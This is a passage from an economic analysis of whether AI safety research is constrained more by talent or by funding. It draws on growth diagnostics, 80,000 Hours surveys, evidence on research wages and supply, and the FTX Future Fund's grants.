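*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later set out how to carry out such a diagnosis. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022), a review of similar methods, lists the four signs these methods look for. An input is probably the binding constraint if its shadow price is high, output changes when its supply changes, people are trying to get round the shortage, and those who need little of it are doing better than those who need a lot.

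### Prices in AI safety

Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses these tests in its fieldwork, expects a binding constraint to be scarce and therefore high in price. For staff, the relevant measures are the pay gap between senior and junior employees, whether that gap is growing, and how long jobs stay open. Mentorship has no hourly market price, so the best substitute may be the number of good applicants each mentor turns away. For funding, the equivalent measure is the quality of the best proposal a fund rejects. If that proposal is nearly as good as the ones the fund accepts, additional money would do a lot of good.

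Salaries are a poor guide to how scarce talent is in this field. AI companies compete for many of the same people to build products, so a high salary may reflect someone's commercial value. Nonprofits may keep pay below what a person's work is worth to them. Economists face the same problem in countries that cap interest rates. The official rate doesn't show how scarce credit is, so they have to estimate its shadow price another way. 80,000 Hours' surveys of leaders were a rough attempt at such an estimate.

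A low price for an input can also mislead. Lippolis reports an objection from the economists Aghion and Durlauf that growth diagnostics can't handle cases where both the supply of an input and the demand for it are missing. In AI safety, experienced research managers might not look for jobs because organisations advertise none, and organisations might not advertise because they expect no suitable applicants. Pay and vacancies would then show no shortage of managers.

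A proper test would need several years of pay data by role and seniority, from both nonprofits and companies, and records of how long each vacancy lasted. It would also need the scores that funds gave to proposals they rejected. Employers and funds presumably have much of this data, but no public source seems to combine it.

### Whether output follows the input

If a shortage of senior researchers limits the field, output should rise after more of them arrive and change little after more junior researchers arrive. Countries that expanded schooling provide rough examples of this kind of test. Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970 while its income per person stagnated, as Santos and Hani show, so a lack of schooling was probably not its main problem. Thailand's schooling and income both rose, but Japanese firms were also building factories there at the time, and the boom might not have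 happened without them.

AI safety has also had sudden changes in funding. Todd estimates that the money committed to effective altruism grew much faster than yearly giving between 2015 and 2021. This looks rather like El Salvador, where more money arrived but investment did not rise with it. The comparison is loose because the figures cover all causes, not just AI safety, and Open Philanthropy deliberately held its giving steady for part of that time. The collapse of FTX is in principle a better test, because research should have carried on much as before if money had been plentiful.

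Using such events requires measuring research output, which is the largest gap in the data. Counts of papers treat minor and important results alike, and they omit policy work and unpublished work inside companies. Hiring also affects output slowly, so a count taken one year after an expansion could show more staff but no more results. 80,000 Hours acknowledged a related problem in 2015, which is that jobs and the people who fill them vary too much for the kind of randomised trial that can measure the effect of adding money to a standard health programme.

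Small trials might still be possible. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose by lottery among those it rates about equally, then compare the work of the lottery's winners and losers two years later. A funder could allocate spare compute in the same way. The results would show the effect of one more place or compute grant, but not the effect of doubling the whole field.

### Efforts to get round a shortage

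Employers usually know what they are short of and try to do without it. In Panama in 2010, foreign workers earned on average 47% more than comparable Panamanians, which suggests that firms were paying a premium for skills they could not find locally. AI safety groups that lacked senior researchers might recruit professors from neighbouring fields, supervise junior researchers in groups, or promote people early. Those that lacked compute would study small models, and those that lacked money would rely on volunteers. In 2015 the head of Animal Charity Evaluators told 80,000 Hours that vegan advocacy charities had many keen volunteers and too little money to hire them, a clear sign of a funding shortage.

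Training programmes are harder to interpret, because they can be common even where few employers complain of a poorly educated workforce. In Ecuador in 2017, 74% of firms offered formal training, the third-highest share in the world, yet fewer than 5% named a poorly educated workforce as a major obstacle. AI safety has many fellowships, but a few foundations pay for most of them, so their number may reflect what grantmakers believed some years ago rather than what research groups lack now. Better evidence would be how the groups spend their unrestricted money and how many hours their senior staff spend on recruiting and teaching.

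### Which organisations do well

The usual example of the fourth test is a desert, where camels thrive and hippos are absent, so water is probably scarce. If senior researchers are scarce, organisations that need few of them should be growing faster than those that need many. For example, introductory courses and large evaluation projects with routine tasks might do well, while small groups built around one experienced scientist would stay rare. If compute is scarce outside the companies, independent researchers should mostly be doing theory, policy and experiments on small models.

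Subsidies can make this test misleading. In South Africa, industries that depend on skilled workers export less than industries that depend on machinery. This fits a shortage of skills, but it could also reflect the apartheid government's decades of subsidies for machinery. In AI safety, funders' preferences work much like a subsidy, and a type of organisation may be common because a large foundation favours it.

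McAleese's count of organisations would be a useful start, since it gives the size of each one. The test would also need each organisation's number of senior staff and spending on compute, along with a list of organisations that closed and projects that never found a founder. That list matters most, because a survey of existing organisations leaves out both groups.

### Reading the signs together

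Lippolis explains that the 2008 paper treats the exercise as Bayesian, meaning that analysts start with a rough probability for each diagnosis and revise it as evidence arrives. Evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one diagnosis than under the others. Thousands of applications for a fellowship would count strongly against a shortage of beginners, but would do little to show whether mentors, money or jobs were scarce, because they would be equally unsurprising in all three cases. A fund with money left over and a long list of good proposals that lack a supervisor would distinguish between these shortages much better.

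The economist Avinash Dixit suggested drawing up tables of how often each cause produces each symptom, as doctors do. Such tables are hard to make for countries and harder for AI safety, which is only a decade or two old and has few comparable fields that anyone has diagnosed. Another economist, Rodriguez, asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. His question is especially relevant where inputs work best together. In the balanced field of 30 seniors and 150 juniors, paying for seniors alone or juniors alone would achieve nothing, so a donor would do better to fund a whole team.

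Any diagnosis can also go out of date. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues thought that growth had made the country's weak institutions a greater hindrance, until they became the next constraint. In the fixed-proportions example, the first ten new seniors add five papers each and the eleventh adds none. A donor who started training seniors when the field had 20 would need to recount them before paying for the next group.

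## What "talent-constrained" can mean

People who call AI safety talent-constrained may mean any of at least five things. A field can meet some of these conditions and not others, so two people can agree about every vacancy, salary and grant and still disagree about whether the field is talent-constrained. Each condition is a different comparison of marginal products. Let M be the useful work that one more person with a given skill would add in a year, w that person's salary, and κ, as before, the work that one more dollar would buy.

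### A worker compared with a salary

Todd's 2015 definition for 80,000 Hours is about a whole cause, such as AI safety or global health, and compares one more worker with a donation equal to that worker's salary. In symbols, a cause is short of a given skill if

M ≫ w × κ

Suppose a researcher who earns $100,000 would write two papers a year, while $100,000 in cash would pay for only half a paper because funders have already backed the best proposals. The field is talent-constrained in this sense. If its main donor then leaves and good proposals go unfunded, $100,000 might pay for two papers. The field would no longer be talent-constrained, even though the researcher is as productive as before. Calling a field talent-constrained is therefore a claim about the value of extra money as well as the value of extra researchers.

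Todd did not say who pays the worker. If the field does, it gives up whatever the salary would have bought, so the worker is the better option only if they produce more than twice as much as the cash would. He accepted that money can always bring in more people at some rate, but thought that this was slow or unusually expensive in a talent-constrained cause.

Being talent-constrained is also a matter of degree, as 80,000 Hours explained in its 2018 article on nine misconceptions about talent gaps. The researcher in the example contributes four times as much as the cash, and a field where a researcher contributed only 1.2 times as much would have a much milder shortage. Even a field that mainly lacks one skill can usually make good use of donations.

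80,000 Hours also pointed out that an organisation can lack both money and talent, or neither. Extra funding does tend to make hiring the harder problem, but several organisations in the 2018 survey said they lacked neither. 80,000 Hours thought that management capacity, the difficulty of coordinating a team or the lack of a good plan might be limiting them instead. An organisation would lack both, it said, if it had a simple model that it could repeat many times with little management, but needed many expensive staff with a rare skill that is hard to measure.

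Todd's definition only compares people with money, so it can't describe well an organisation that lacks both or one that lacks neither. Lacking both must mean that M and κ are both high compared with those of other organisations, and lacking neither must mean that both are low.

### A job compared with earning to give

80,000 Hours and others sometimes used a different definition for a single organisation. By this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained if people who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Let d be what such a person could donate each year, and M′ what the organisation would achieve with the post if that person did not take it. The condition is then

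M − M′ > d × κ

If another candidate would take the job, M′ is that candidate's work. Otherwise the job would stay unfilled, and M′ is whatever the organisation could do with the unspent salary.

Under this definition, two organisations that would gain equally from a hire can differ in whether they count as talent-constrained, solely because companies pay more for one hire's skills. 80,000 Hours admitted this odd consequence in a footnote. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each would value the right person's work at $150,000 a year in donations. The chief operating officer could earn enough in business to donate $200,000 a year, while the organiser could donate $10,000. Only the second organisation would count as talent-constrained.

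Readers also argued about which costs belong in the comparison. 80,000 Hours had explained slow hiring by the cost of finding, training and managing people. In the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, one reader pointed out that these costs were also reasons to earn to give, since a donation takes up no manager's time. The person who wrote the survey question replied that a donation spent on a new employee brings the same costs. The reader answered that an organisation already growing as fast as it could would spend the money on something else, such as higher salaries, advertising or grants to others. The reader was right about such organisations, which were the ones 80,000 Hours' explanation was about.

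### Posts that stay empty

Most people probably take "talent-constrained" to mean that an organisation can't fill its vacancies. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this meaning with two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people. The first would gain a lot from a suitable applicant but almost nothing from more money, and the reverse is true of the second.

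An empty post may also mean that the pay is too low. In *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, Naik (2014) asked why an organisation with money would say it couldn't hire. One of his explanations was a real lack of suitable people, but he found it more convincing that organisations want to avoid large pay differences between colleagues and that their funders behave irrationally.

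When an organisation wants to pay its staff equally, hiring one more person can cost much more than that person's salary. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation with ten equally paid staff has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and gives everyone the same raise to be fair. Its wage bill rises from 10 to 12.1 times the original salary, so the new hire costs 2.1 original salaries. If the new hire's work were worth 1.5 original salaries, the organisation would be right to leave the post empty, but its managers might still complain of a talent shortage. 80,000 Hours added that higher pay may attract few extra candidates if the people an organisation wants don't care much about money, and may attract some who are motivated mainly by money.

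One commenter suggested calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it can't find the people it needs even when it offers competitive pay. This condition is useful in AI safety because nonprofits recruit from the same pool as AI companies. A nonprofit that loses every good candidate to a company's higher offer is short of money as well as people.

### Valued staff and missing skills

The large sums that leaders named in 80,000 Hours' surveys are estimates of (M − M′) ÷ κ for someone already found and trained. A low κ raises these estimates, as does a high M. 80,000 Hours' 2019 recap argued that very high values were at least possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. That is an average, and GiveWell would not lose $4 million in donations if one person left. But an employee who made its recommendations 3%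 better would add the equivalent of $3 million a year, before costs.

An employer has also already vetted its existing employees, and vetting can take a long time. After Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that its staff usually could not judge the candidates well until about two months into an in-person trial.

In its 2018 article, 80,000 Hours recommended naming the specific skill a field lacks instead of talking about talent in general. M may be far above w × κ for one skill and below it for most others. For AI, the article listed machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work on safety, people who could run operations at a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts who could work in influential government posts. It also listed researchers who could do "disentanglement", breaking a vague problem into questions that other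 people can study.

A shortage of that last skill can make other people less useful. In 2017 Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute argued that most research and practical work on AI policy had to wait for progress on disentanglement, and that until then even extremely talented people couldn't contribute directly. If he was right, M was very high for a few people and close to zero for a much larger group of able ones. Newcomers who heard only that AI policy needed talent would have wrongly concluded that it needed them. 80,000 Hours argued more generally that the more specific the profile an employer wants, the harder the job is to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help.

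A shortage of one skill may also end before anyone can train for it. Organisations tend to describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone deciding what to study has to think 5 to 20 years ahead. In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders which skills they would need over five years, which is closer to what a student wants to know.

### Three hard cases

The five meanings give different answers when an organisation has some of what it needs.

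| Meaning | Hundreds apply, nobody is hired | Ten good people, no money | Money and applicants, no manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker adds much more than the salary in cash | Yes, if suitable | No | Only a manager |
| Taking the job beats earning to give | Yes, if suitable | Usually not | Only a manager |
| Posts stay empty | Yes | No | Perhaps not, as the group may not advertise |
| Leaders put a high cash value on current staff | Probably | No | Yes |
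| The group lacks one skill | Yes | No | Yes, management |

The group that had hundreds of applicants and hired no one is talent-constrained by almost any definition, whether none of the applicants could do the job or several could and the group failed to recognise them.

The group that would hire ten people if it had the money is clearly funding-constrained. A volunteer who needed no salary would help it about as much as a donation of one salary, because it would use the donation to hire someone equally good. Its leader would also accept a fairly modest sum for losing a typical employee, since one of those ten people could take over.

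The group without a manager causes the most confusion. Open Philanthropy was close to this position in 2018. It had more than 100 strong applications for its research posts, interviewed 59 people, gave 17 of them trials and hired five. It thought several of the others might do well there one day, but said it lacked the capacity to use all the talent available. In a 2019 survey, leaders rated how talent-constrained their organisations were, and the lowest score was for those that could hire many outstanding people if they had the money or the capacity to absorb them. On that scale, a group like this is hardly talent-constrained at all. Yet it might value its current analysts in the millions, and another experienced manager could let it take on several of the people it had rejected.

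A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2018 explanation thought much of the confusion came from using "talent-constrained" for two kinds of job. Organisations wanted to hire nearly everyone who could lead a research group or run operations, partly because such people need little supervision. Junior jobs had many more good candidates than openings, and even a manager who only trained people could not look after dozens of them.

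### What rejected applicants heard

Some people changed their plans because they had heard that effective altruism, and AI safety in particular, badly needed talent. One forum post described a year in which about twenty applications for such jobs led to no offers. By early 2020 it had more votes than any other post on the forum, which suggests that many readers recognised the experience.

The complaint came back in February 2026, when a job-seeker called Nick published *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. He wrote that every new post on 80,000 Hours' job board seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials, and asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were urgent and they had money. The manager of the job board replied that these applicants often lacked the particular skills and background knowledge a job required. He added that a cause can need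 more people even when its organisations don't have the management capacity to absorb them.

Nick was not satisfied. He argued that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least training, so its pickiness is a sign that talent is plentiful. Technology companies, he said, hired fast during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained people who were not yet a perfect fit. He added that if organisations lacked the capacity to manage newcomers, they should spend their money on managers and training. The argument about managers is good because it follows from the job board manager's own explanation. The comparison with technology companies is weaker. Another commenter noted that Google had nearly 50,000 staff in 2013, and an employer of that size can take risks on new hires that a team of fifteen can't.

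The low odds of being hired are compatible with a real shortage. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2018 that a typical employer accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire would accept 3% to 30% and still reject most people. One 80,000 Hours employee who ran five hiring rounds there received 91 to 137 applications each time. 80,000 Hours also complained that people overlooked jobs in universities, government and companies, which could absorb far more newcomers than effective altruist nonprofits.

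But an employer's shortage may be real without helping the applicant. If the next person on the list would do the job nearly as well, M − M′ is close to zero, and the applicant is right to feel unneeded. A commenter on Nick's post compared the recruiting message to a restaurant's advertisement for a dish that runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement is accurate, but most of the people who crossed town for the dish are annoyed and may not return. The commenter suggested that the restaurant keep advertising but say how many portions there are. 80,000 Hours had made a similar suggestion in 2018, that organisations publish how many people apply for each job.

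Other commenters questioned what employers meant by "suitable". One claimed, based on conversations with mid-career people, that effective altruism organisations preferred candidates with a couple of years in the movement to people who had held much more responsible jobs elsewhere. This is only an impression, but comparing how the two groups perform after hiring could test it. If it is correct, employers are creating part of the shortage of experienced people themselves.

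### Different causes, different gaps

Spartz (2018), in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap*, argued that people disagreed about whether effective altruism (EA) lacked money or talent because they were thinking of different causes. She estimated that charities fighting global poverty needed only about ten more people from the movement but lacked $86 million a year. Filling that gap would take 1,720 people, each donating half of a $100,000 salary. She estimated that work on AI needed about 50 more people and hardly any money, since even large funders found that many projects had no room for their grants. She was least confident in the figure of 50. One commenter replied that if the whole AI alignment community had about 50 members at the time, her estimate meant it needed to double in size.

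Her central point is right, and 80,000 Hours included it in its list of nine misconceptions later that year. But her numbers measure the size of a gap, not how much good filling each part of it would do. A cause could need 50 people whose work is worth little more than their salaries, or five whose work is worth twenty times as much.

Todd replied that when 80,000 Hours called the landscape more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, it typically meant that people in the movement could do more good through direct work than through earning to give. This claim depended on 80,000 Hours' view of which causes mattered most, so a donor who cared mainly about global poverty could accept all of its evidence and still reject the conclusion.

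A cause's main constraint can also change quickly. In 2015 Todd named factory farming as the main exception to his argument, because it lacked money more than people. Spartz thought it had the largest talent gap of any cause, at over 100 people. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in that area, had said in 2017 that the main constraint had switched from money to people within two years, largely because his foundation had started funding the cause. Another commenter thought the talent gap was mostly due to a lack of funding, because animal charities paid badly even by nonprofit standards.

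Spartz noted that whether a cause has a funding gap can depend on whether one agrees with its main funder. In animal welfare, Bollard had a say over nearly half of all funding, so a project he disliked could be short of money even though the cause was otherwise well funded. She thought AI had enough independent funders to avoid this problem. That is harder to believe now that one foundation probably supplies more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Even in 2018, a commenter said that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on AI and needed funding.

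### The 2026 summit survey

In a February survey of people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was currently the binding constraint on AI safety, according to the organisers' summary. The summit is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

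The survey had no question about this. The organisers asked how likely an existential catastrophe was, when AI would be able to do most jobs, and which risks and types of work should get more resources. The statement about talent comes from a separate part of the summary, on themes in the memos attendees wrote for the meeting. The organisers didn't say how many memos made the claim, so 59 is not the number of people who endorsed it, and readers can't compare the strength of agreement with the ratings leaders gave in 2017 and 2018.

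The statement also fits several of the meanings above. Some memo writers may have had vacancies they couldn't fill, while others may have had money and applicants but too few managers. One reader of the summary asked which talents the field lacked, and the answers on types of work give some indication. Asked to choose up to three types that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and US-China relations came top. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than to train more juniors, and said that most existing fellowships worked as internship programmes for AI companies. If these views were typical, most of the missing people were not junior technical researchers.

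One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another, from circles around Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House, an office in Oxford. The commenter said the organisers then asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same circles, polled them, and presented the result as what AI safety leaders think. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another critic doubted that so large a gathering could consist of leaders, and named five schools of thought that a representative meeting would include, such as academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. One attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented.

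An organiser agreed that the summit had selected people who worry about existential risk, but denied that the memos had influenced them much. Staff highlighted some memos at first but soon let attendees' votes decide which were prominent. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organiser also said the main impression from the answers was that attendees differed widely.

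This is a reasonable defence of the survey answers, but a weaker one of the statement about talent, which came from the memos. The choice of guests also matters more for that statement, because most people who lead an established organisation have already found funding. A researcher whose proposal every fund had rejected would be more likely to say that AI safety lacks money, but much less likely to be invited.

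## Whether more money brings more researchers

A donor who thinks AI safety is short of people may still be able to help by giving money, if higher pay or more jobs would attract the people it lacks. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when its pay rises by 1%. With N for the number of suitable researchers and w for their pay, it is

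ε = (percentage change in N) ÷ (percentage change in w)

When ε is low, employers with more money mostly bid up one another's salaries. Suppose a field spends its whole budget of $10 million on 100 researchers at $100,000 each, and donors then double the budget. If employers compete until they have spent it all, the number of researchers is multiplied by 2^(ε/(1+ε)), and higher pay absorbs the rest of the money:

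| ε | Researchers | Pay of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 0.25 | 115 | $174,000 |
| 1 | 141 | $141,000 |
| 4 | 174 | $115,000 |
| No limit | 200 | $100,000 |

The elasticity usually rises with time, because some people can change jobs within months while others need years of training. A field might have an elasticity of 0.25 in the year after a windfall and 4 a decade later. 80,000 Hours gave a similar explanation in 2018 for the shortages in its top causes, which it traced to large new funders arriving from 2014.

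The elasticity of supply also differs between jobs. The policy fellowship that drew thousands of applications could presumably have filled many more places without raising pay. Supply is probably much less elastic for the senior people needed to supervise those fellows. More money can therefore bring in beginners quickly and still do little about the shortage of supervisors.

### What one more hire costs

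If an employer pays everyone in a role the same, the cost of one more person is

w × (1 + 1/ε)

The first part is the newcomer's salary, and the second is the raise for everyone else. In 80,000 Hours' example, ten equally paid staff get a 10% raise so that an eleventh will join. The elasticity ε is then 1, and the formula gives two old salaries, close to the exact cost of 2.1. If ε were 0.25, the newcomer would cost about five old salaries.

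The rule of equal pay accounts for nearly half of the 2.1, since the newcomer's salary is 1.1 and the raises for the other ten add 1.0. The organisation could instead pay the newcomer alone double the old salary and spend slightly less. If only two of the ten do the same job as the newcomer and get the raise, the cost falls to 1.3. 80,000 Hours similarly recommended that organisations seriously consider raising salaries for a role they can't fill, though it doubted that this would fully solve the problem.

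Its reasons for doubt included that higher pay doesn't remove the costs of finding and training candidates, and that high salaries can be bad publicity. Another was that suitable people may not care much about money. This is probably true of people who already work at nonprofits, since they accepted the existing salaries, but it may not be true of people who turned those jobs down.

### AI companies as competing employers

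Many technical researchers could work for an AI company instead of a nonprofit. Suppose the nonprofit offers $150,000 and the company offers three times as much, $450,000, which is roughly the gap between Anthropic's entry-level economists and American professors. A 10% raise at the nonprofit would reduce the difference from $300,000 to $285,000, which would probably change few minds. Matching the company's salaries would cost a nonprofit with 20 researchers another $6 million a year. Even then, the company could also offer shares and access to its newest models.

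The supply of researchers might therefore respond weakly to a small raise but strongly to a very large one. If so, nonprofits' experience with small raises would make higher pay look less useful than it is.

Higher pay can also help a single organisation recruit while doing little for the field. If the organisation hires from another safety group, the field has no more researchers than before. The same may be true if it hires from a company's safety team, whereas a hire from a company's product team adds a researcher to the field. Before funding higher salaries, a donor should ask where the group's recent hires came from.

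Companies might respond to higher offers by raising their own. *Defensive Hiring*, a theoretical paper in economics, describes dominant firms that employ many researchers at above-market wages to make competitors less likely to innovate. In its model, this motive is strongest when innovations are small, new firms are inefficient at research and entering the market is expensive. Frontier AI is expensive to enter, but its innovations have not been small. A safety nonprofit also doesn't compete for a company's customers, so the company has less reason to outbid it than to outbid another AI developer.

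### Defence research and scientists' wages

Economists have studied how much of governments' heavy spending on other sciences ended up in higher wages. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used wage data from the Current Population Survey of American households. He found that federal spending on research and development (R&D) raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because most R&D spending is on salaries, he concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

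Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a column about Goolsbee's study, says that the study covered 1968 to 1994 and that most of the money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee's own summary says only "a significant fraction". The column also reports that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, had no similar gain. This makes it more likely that defence spending caused the raises.

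Goolsbee also found that the spending made research more expensive for companies that received none of it. For instance, a computer manufacturer without federal money had to pay its electrical engineers more. A small AI safety group could be in the same position if it competed for staff with groups that a large foundation had just funded.

Later evidence is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, put the increase at 4.3%. According to that abstract, the study used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms, and used predicted changes in defence research to separate cause from effect. Its analysis of wages and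 employment suggested that firms had employed more research staff, rather than only paying existing staff more. So the supply of researchers can grow with funding even when wages also rise.

Philanthropists in AI safety fund a tiny share of the world's machine-learning researchers, whereas the American government was a major source of jobs for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Philanthropists could probably recruit from the wider profession without raising its wages much, so Goolsbee's result may be too pessimistic for them. The result applies better to people who already have years of experience in AI safety, because there are few of them and the same few funders pay for many of their jobs.

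### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the American government increased the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a rise of 76% after consumer-price inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that as the budget grew, the number of postdocs rose rapidly but the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Postdocs have a doctorate and work in these laboratories on temporary contracts. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad.

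The money therefore did bring in more researchers, but mostly ones who needed to work in someone else's laboratory. Growth was more even in the study's other figures, with senior life-science faculty increasing by 13% and biology postdocs by 18%. From 1997 to 2003, the number of new grants rose by 30% and their average value by 59%, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the extra value may have paid for assistants, so these figures don't show how much went into higher wages.

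Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling had increased scientific output. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren's study of scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning made only a small difference to how much these scientists published. But most of those years came before the doubling, and the scientists who missed a grant may have found money elsewhere. The quality of research could also have improved without increasing the number of publications.

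When the doubling ended, the budget stopped keeping up with inflation and was worth 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004. The success rate for applications from previously funded scientists fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's work.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a formula that economists use for investment in machinery:

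K(this year) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year)

A field of 1,000 researchers in which 5% leave each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years by growing by 200 a year, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth, but only 100 a year after that. A programme built to train 290 people a year would then have to shrink by almost two-thirds. If the same growth were spread evenly over 20 years, the field would never need more than about 148 newcomers in a year.

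Fast growth is also disruptive. If the cost of disruption rises with the square of the change, that cost is 25 times as high for opening five laboratories in one year as for opening one, but only five times as high for opening one a year for five years. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend growing slowly.

The NIH experience is a useful warning for AI safety because in both fields junior researchers depend on senior ones, and a single funder is large enough for its decisions to affect the whole field. The roughly 2,000 people expected in research fellowships in 2026 could face the same problem as the postdocs if the number of senior jobs doesn't grow too. But foundations can pay for senior salaries and new organisations, whereas in biomedicine universities largely decided how many faculty posts to create. The advice to grow slowly also assumes there is no deadline. A funder who expects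 the most dangerous AI systems within a few years may reasonably accept a lot of waste to get more research done before then.

Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that the American government had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. He thought the way higher education worked limited their response, and considered programmes that would increase supply directly. In AI safety, this is an argument for paying for training as well as salaries, although training also takes up supervisors' time.

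### Large offers to established scientists

Established scientists from neighbouring fields might be a faster source of senior researchers, since many can already run a research group. The difficulty is persuading them to change topic. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for research on topics it had chosen. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that it takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, a change Myers considered small.

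*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists cared much more about how close a topic was to their previous work than about the money on offer. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder in AI safety should therefore get more for its money from a machine-learning professor who already studies why models fail than from an eminent physicist.

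Even at $1 million a year each, such offers could be worthwhile. Fifty scientists would cost $50 million a year, and if each supervised five juniors, they would provide 250 places in a field where McAleese counted 604 full-time technical staff in 2025. This is only a rough illustration, because the NIH money paid for research, not personal income, and a move into AI safety could be a much larger change than the ones Myers studied. In the published version of his paper, Myers adds that the extra cost of directing research towards chosen topics may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursued those grants. This is some evidence against the fear that money mainly attracts weaker people.

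Funding a scientist to start a new group also avoids the problem of equal pay, because the group has no existing staff who would need a raise. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016 with a grant to help Stuart Russell launch his centre at Berkeley.

Evidence from Germany suggests how much scientists can matter to research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of human capital (scientists and their skills) reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

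This is a good reason for funders to try hard to keep their senior researchers. It is weaker evidence about how easily money could bring in new ones, because Nazi Germany was an unusually bad place to recruit replacements. It also provides little evidence about the value of computing power, since many AI experiments depend on chips far more than German science of the time depended on its buildings.

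Prizes are another way to attract established scientists. The funder doesn't have to decide in advance whom to trust, and pays only for a result. But someone must be able to check the result, which is hard for vague questions about how future AI systems will behave. Entrants also have to fund their own time and experiments, so a prize mostly suits people whose jobs already let them work on the problem. An entrant with a one in fifty chance of winning a $1 million prize would get $20,000 on average, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to leave an AI company.

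## Money for AI safety since 2021

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruism lost more than a third of the money Todd had estimated donors had committed to it. By the next summer, some small AI safety projects could not find a funder. Three years later, one foundation was planning to give the field over $1 billion in a single year, and thousands of Anthropic's staff were about to become rich. Some groups are still short of money.

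### Fields, kinds of project and organisations

An organisation is funding-constrained if it has a good project and people ready to start but can't pay them. A kind of project, such as independent research by newcomers, is funding-constrained if good proposals go unfunded because the funders who like them have run out of money, or because no funder likes them. This can happen even if other funders have billions in reserve. A field is funding-constrained if another dollar given through its existing funders would buy a lot of useful work.

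The definition for a field depends on where those funders would send the dollar. Let κ₁ be the work that one more dollar buys in the first kind of project, and s₁ the share of each new dollar that reaches it. For the whole field,

κ = s₁κ₁ + s₂κ₂ + …

Suppose an extra $100,000 produces one useful study if it goes to testing AI models and four if it goes to policy research. If funders put 95% of new money into testing, an extra $100,000 produces 1.15 studies on average, so new money seems to help the field as a whole only slightly more than it helps testing. If they split new money evenly, the average is 2.5. The average changes with the split even though the available projects are the same, so a donor who can choose where to give learns little from it.

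### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other founders of the exchange. It hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, across several causes. By August it had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $73 million in all of 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million, so the Future Fund was already the second-largest funder.

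The fund gave $5 million to the research company Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant; $1.5 million to the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine for theoretical work on alignment; and $30,000 for a set of conference prizes. It accepted only about 4% of applications even though it had more money than it could easily spend, so a high rejection rate is poor evidence that a field lacks money.

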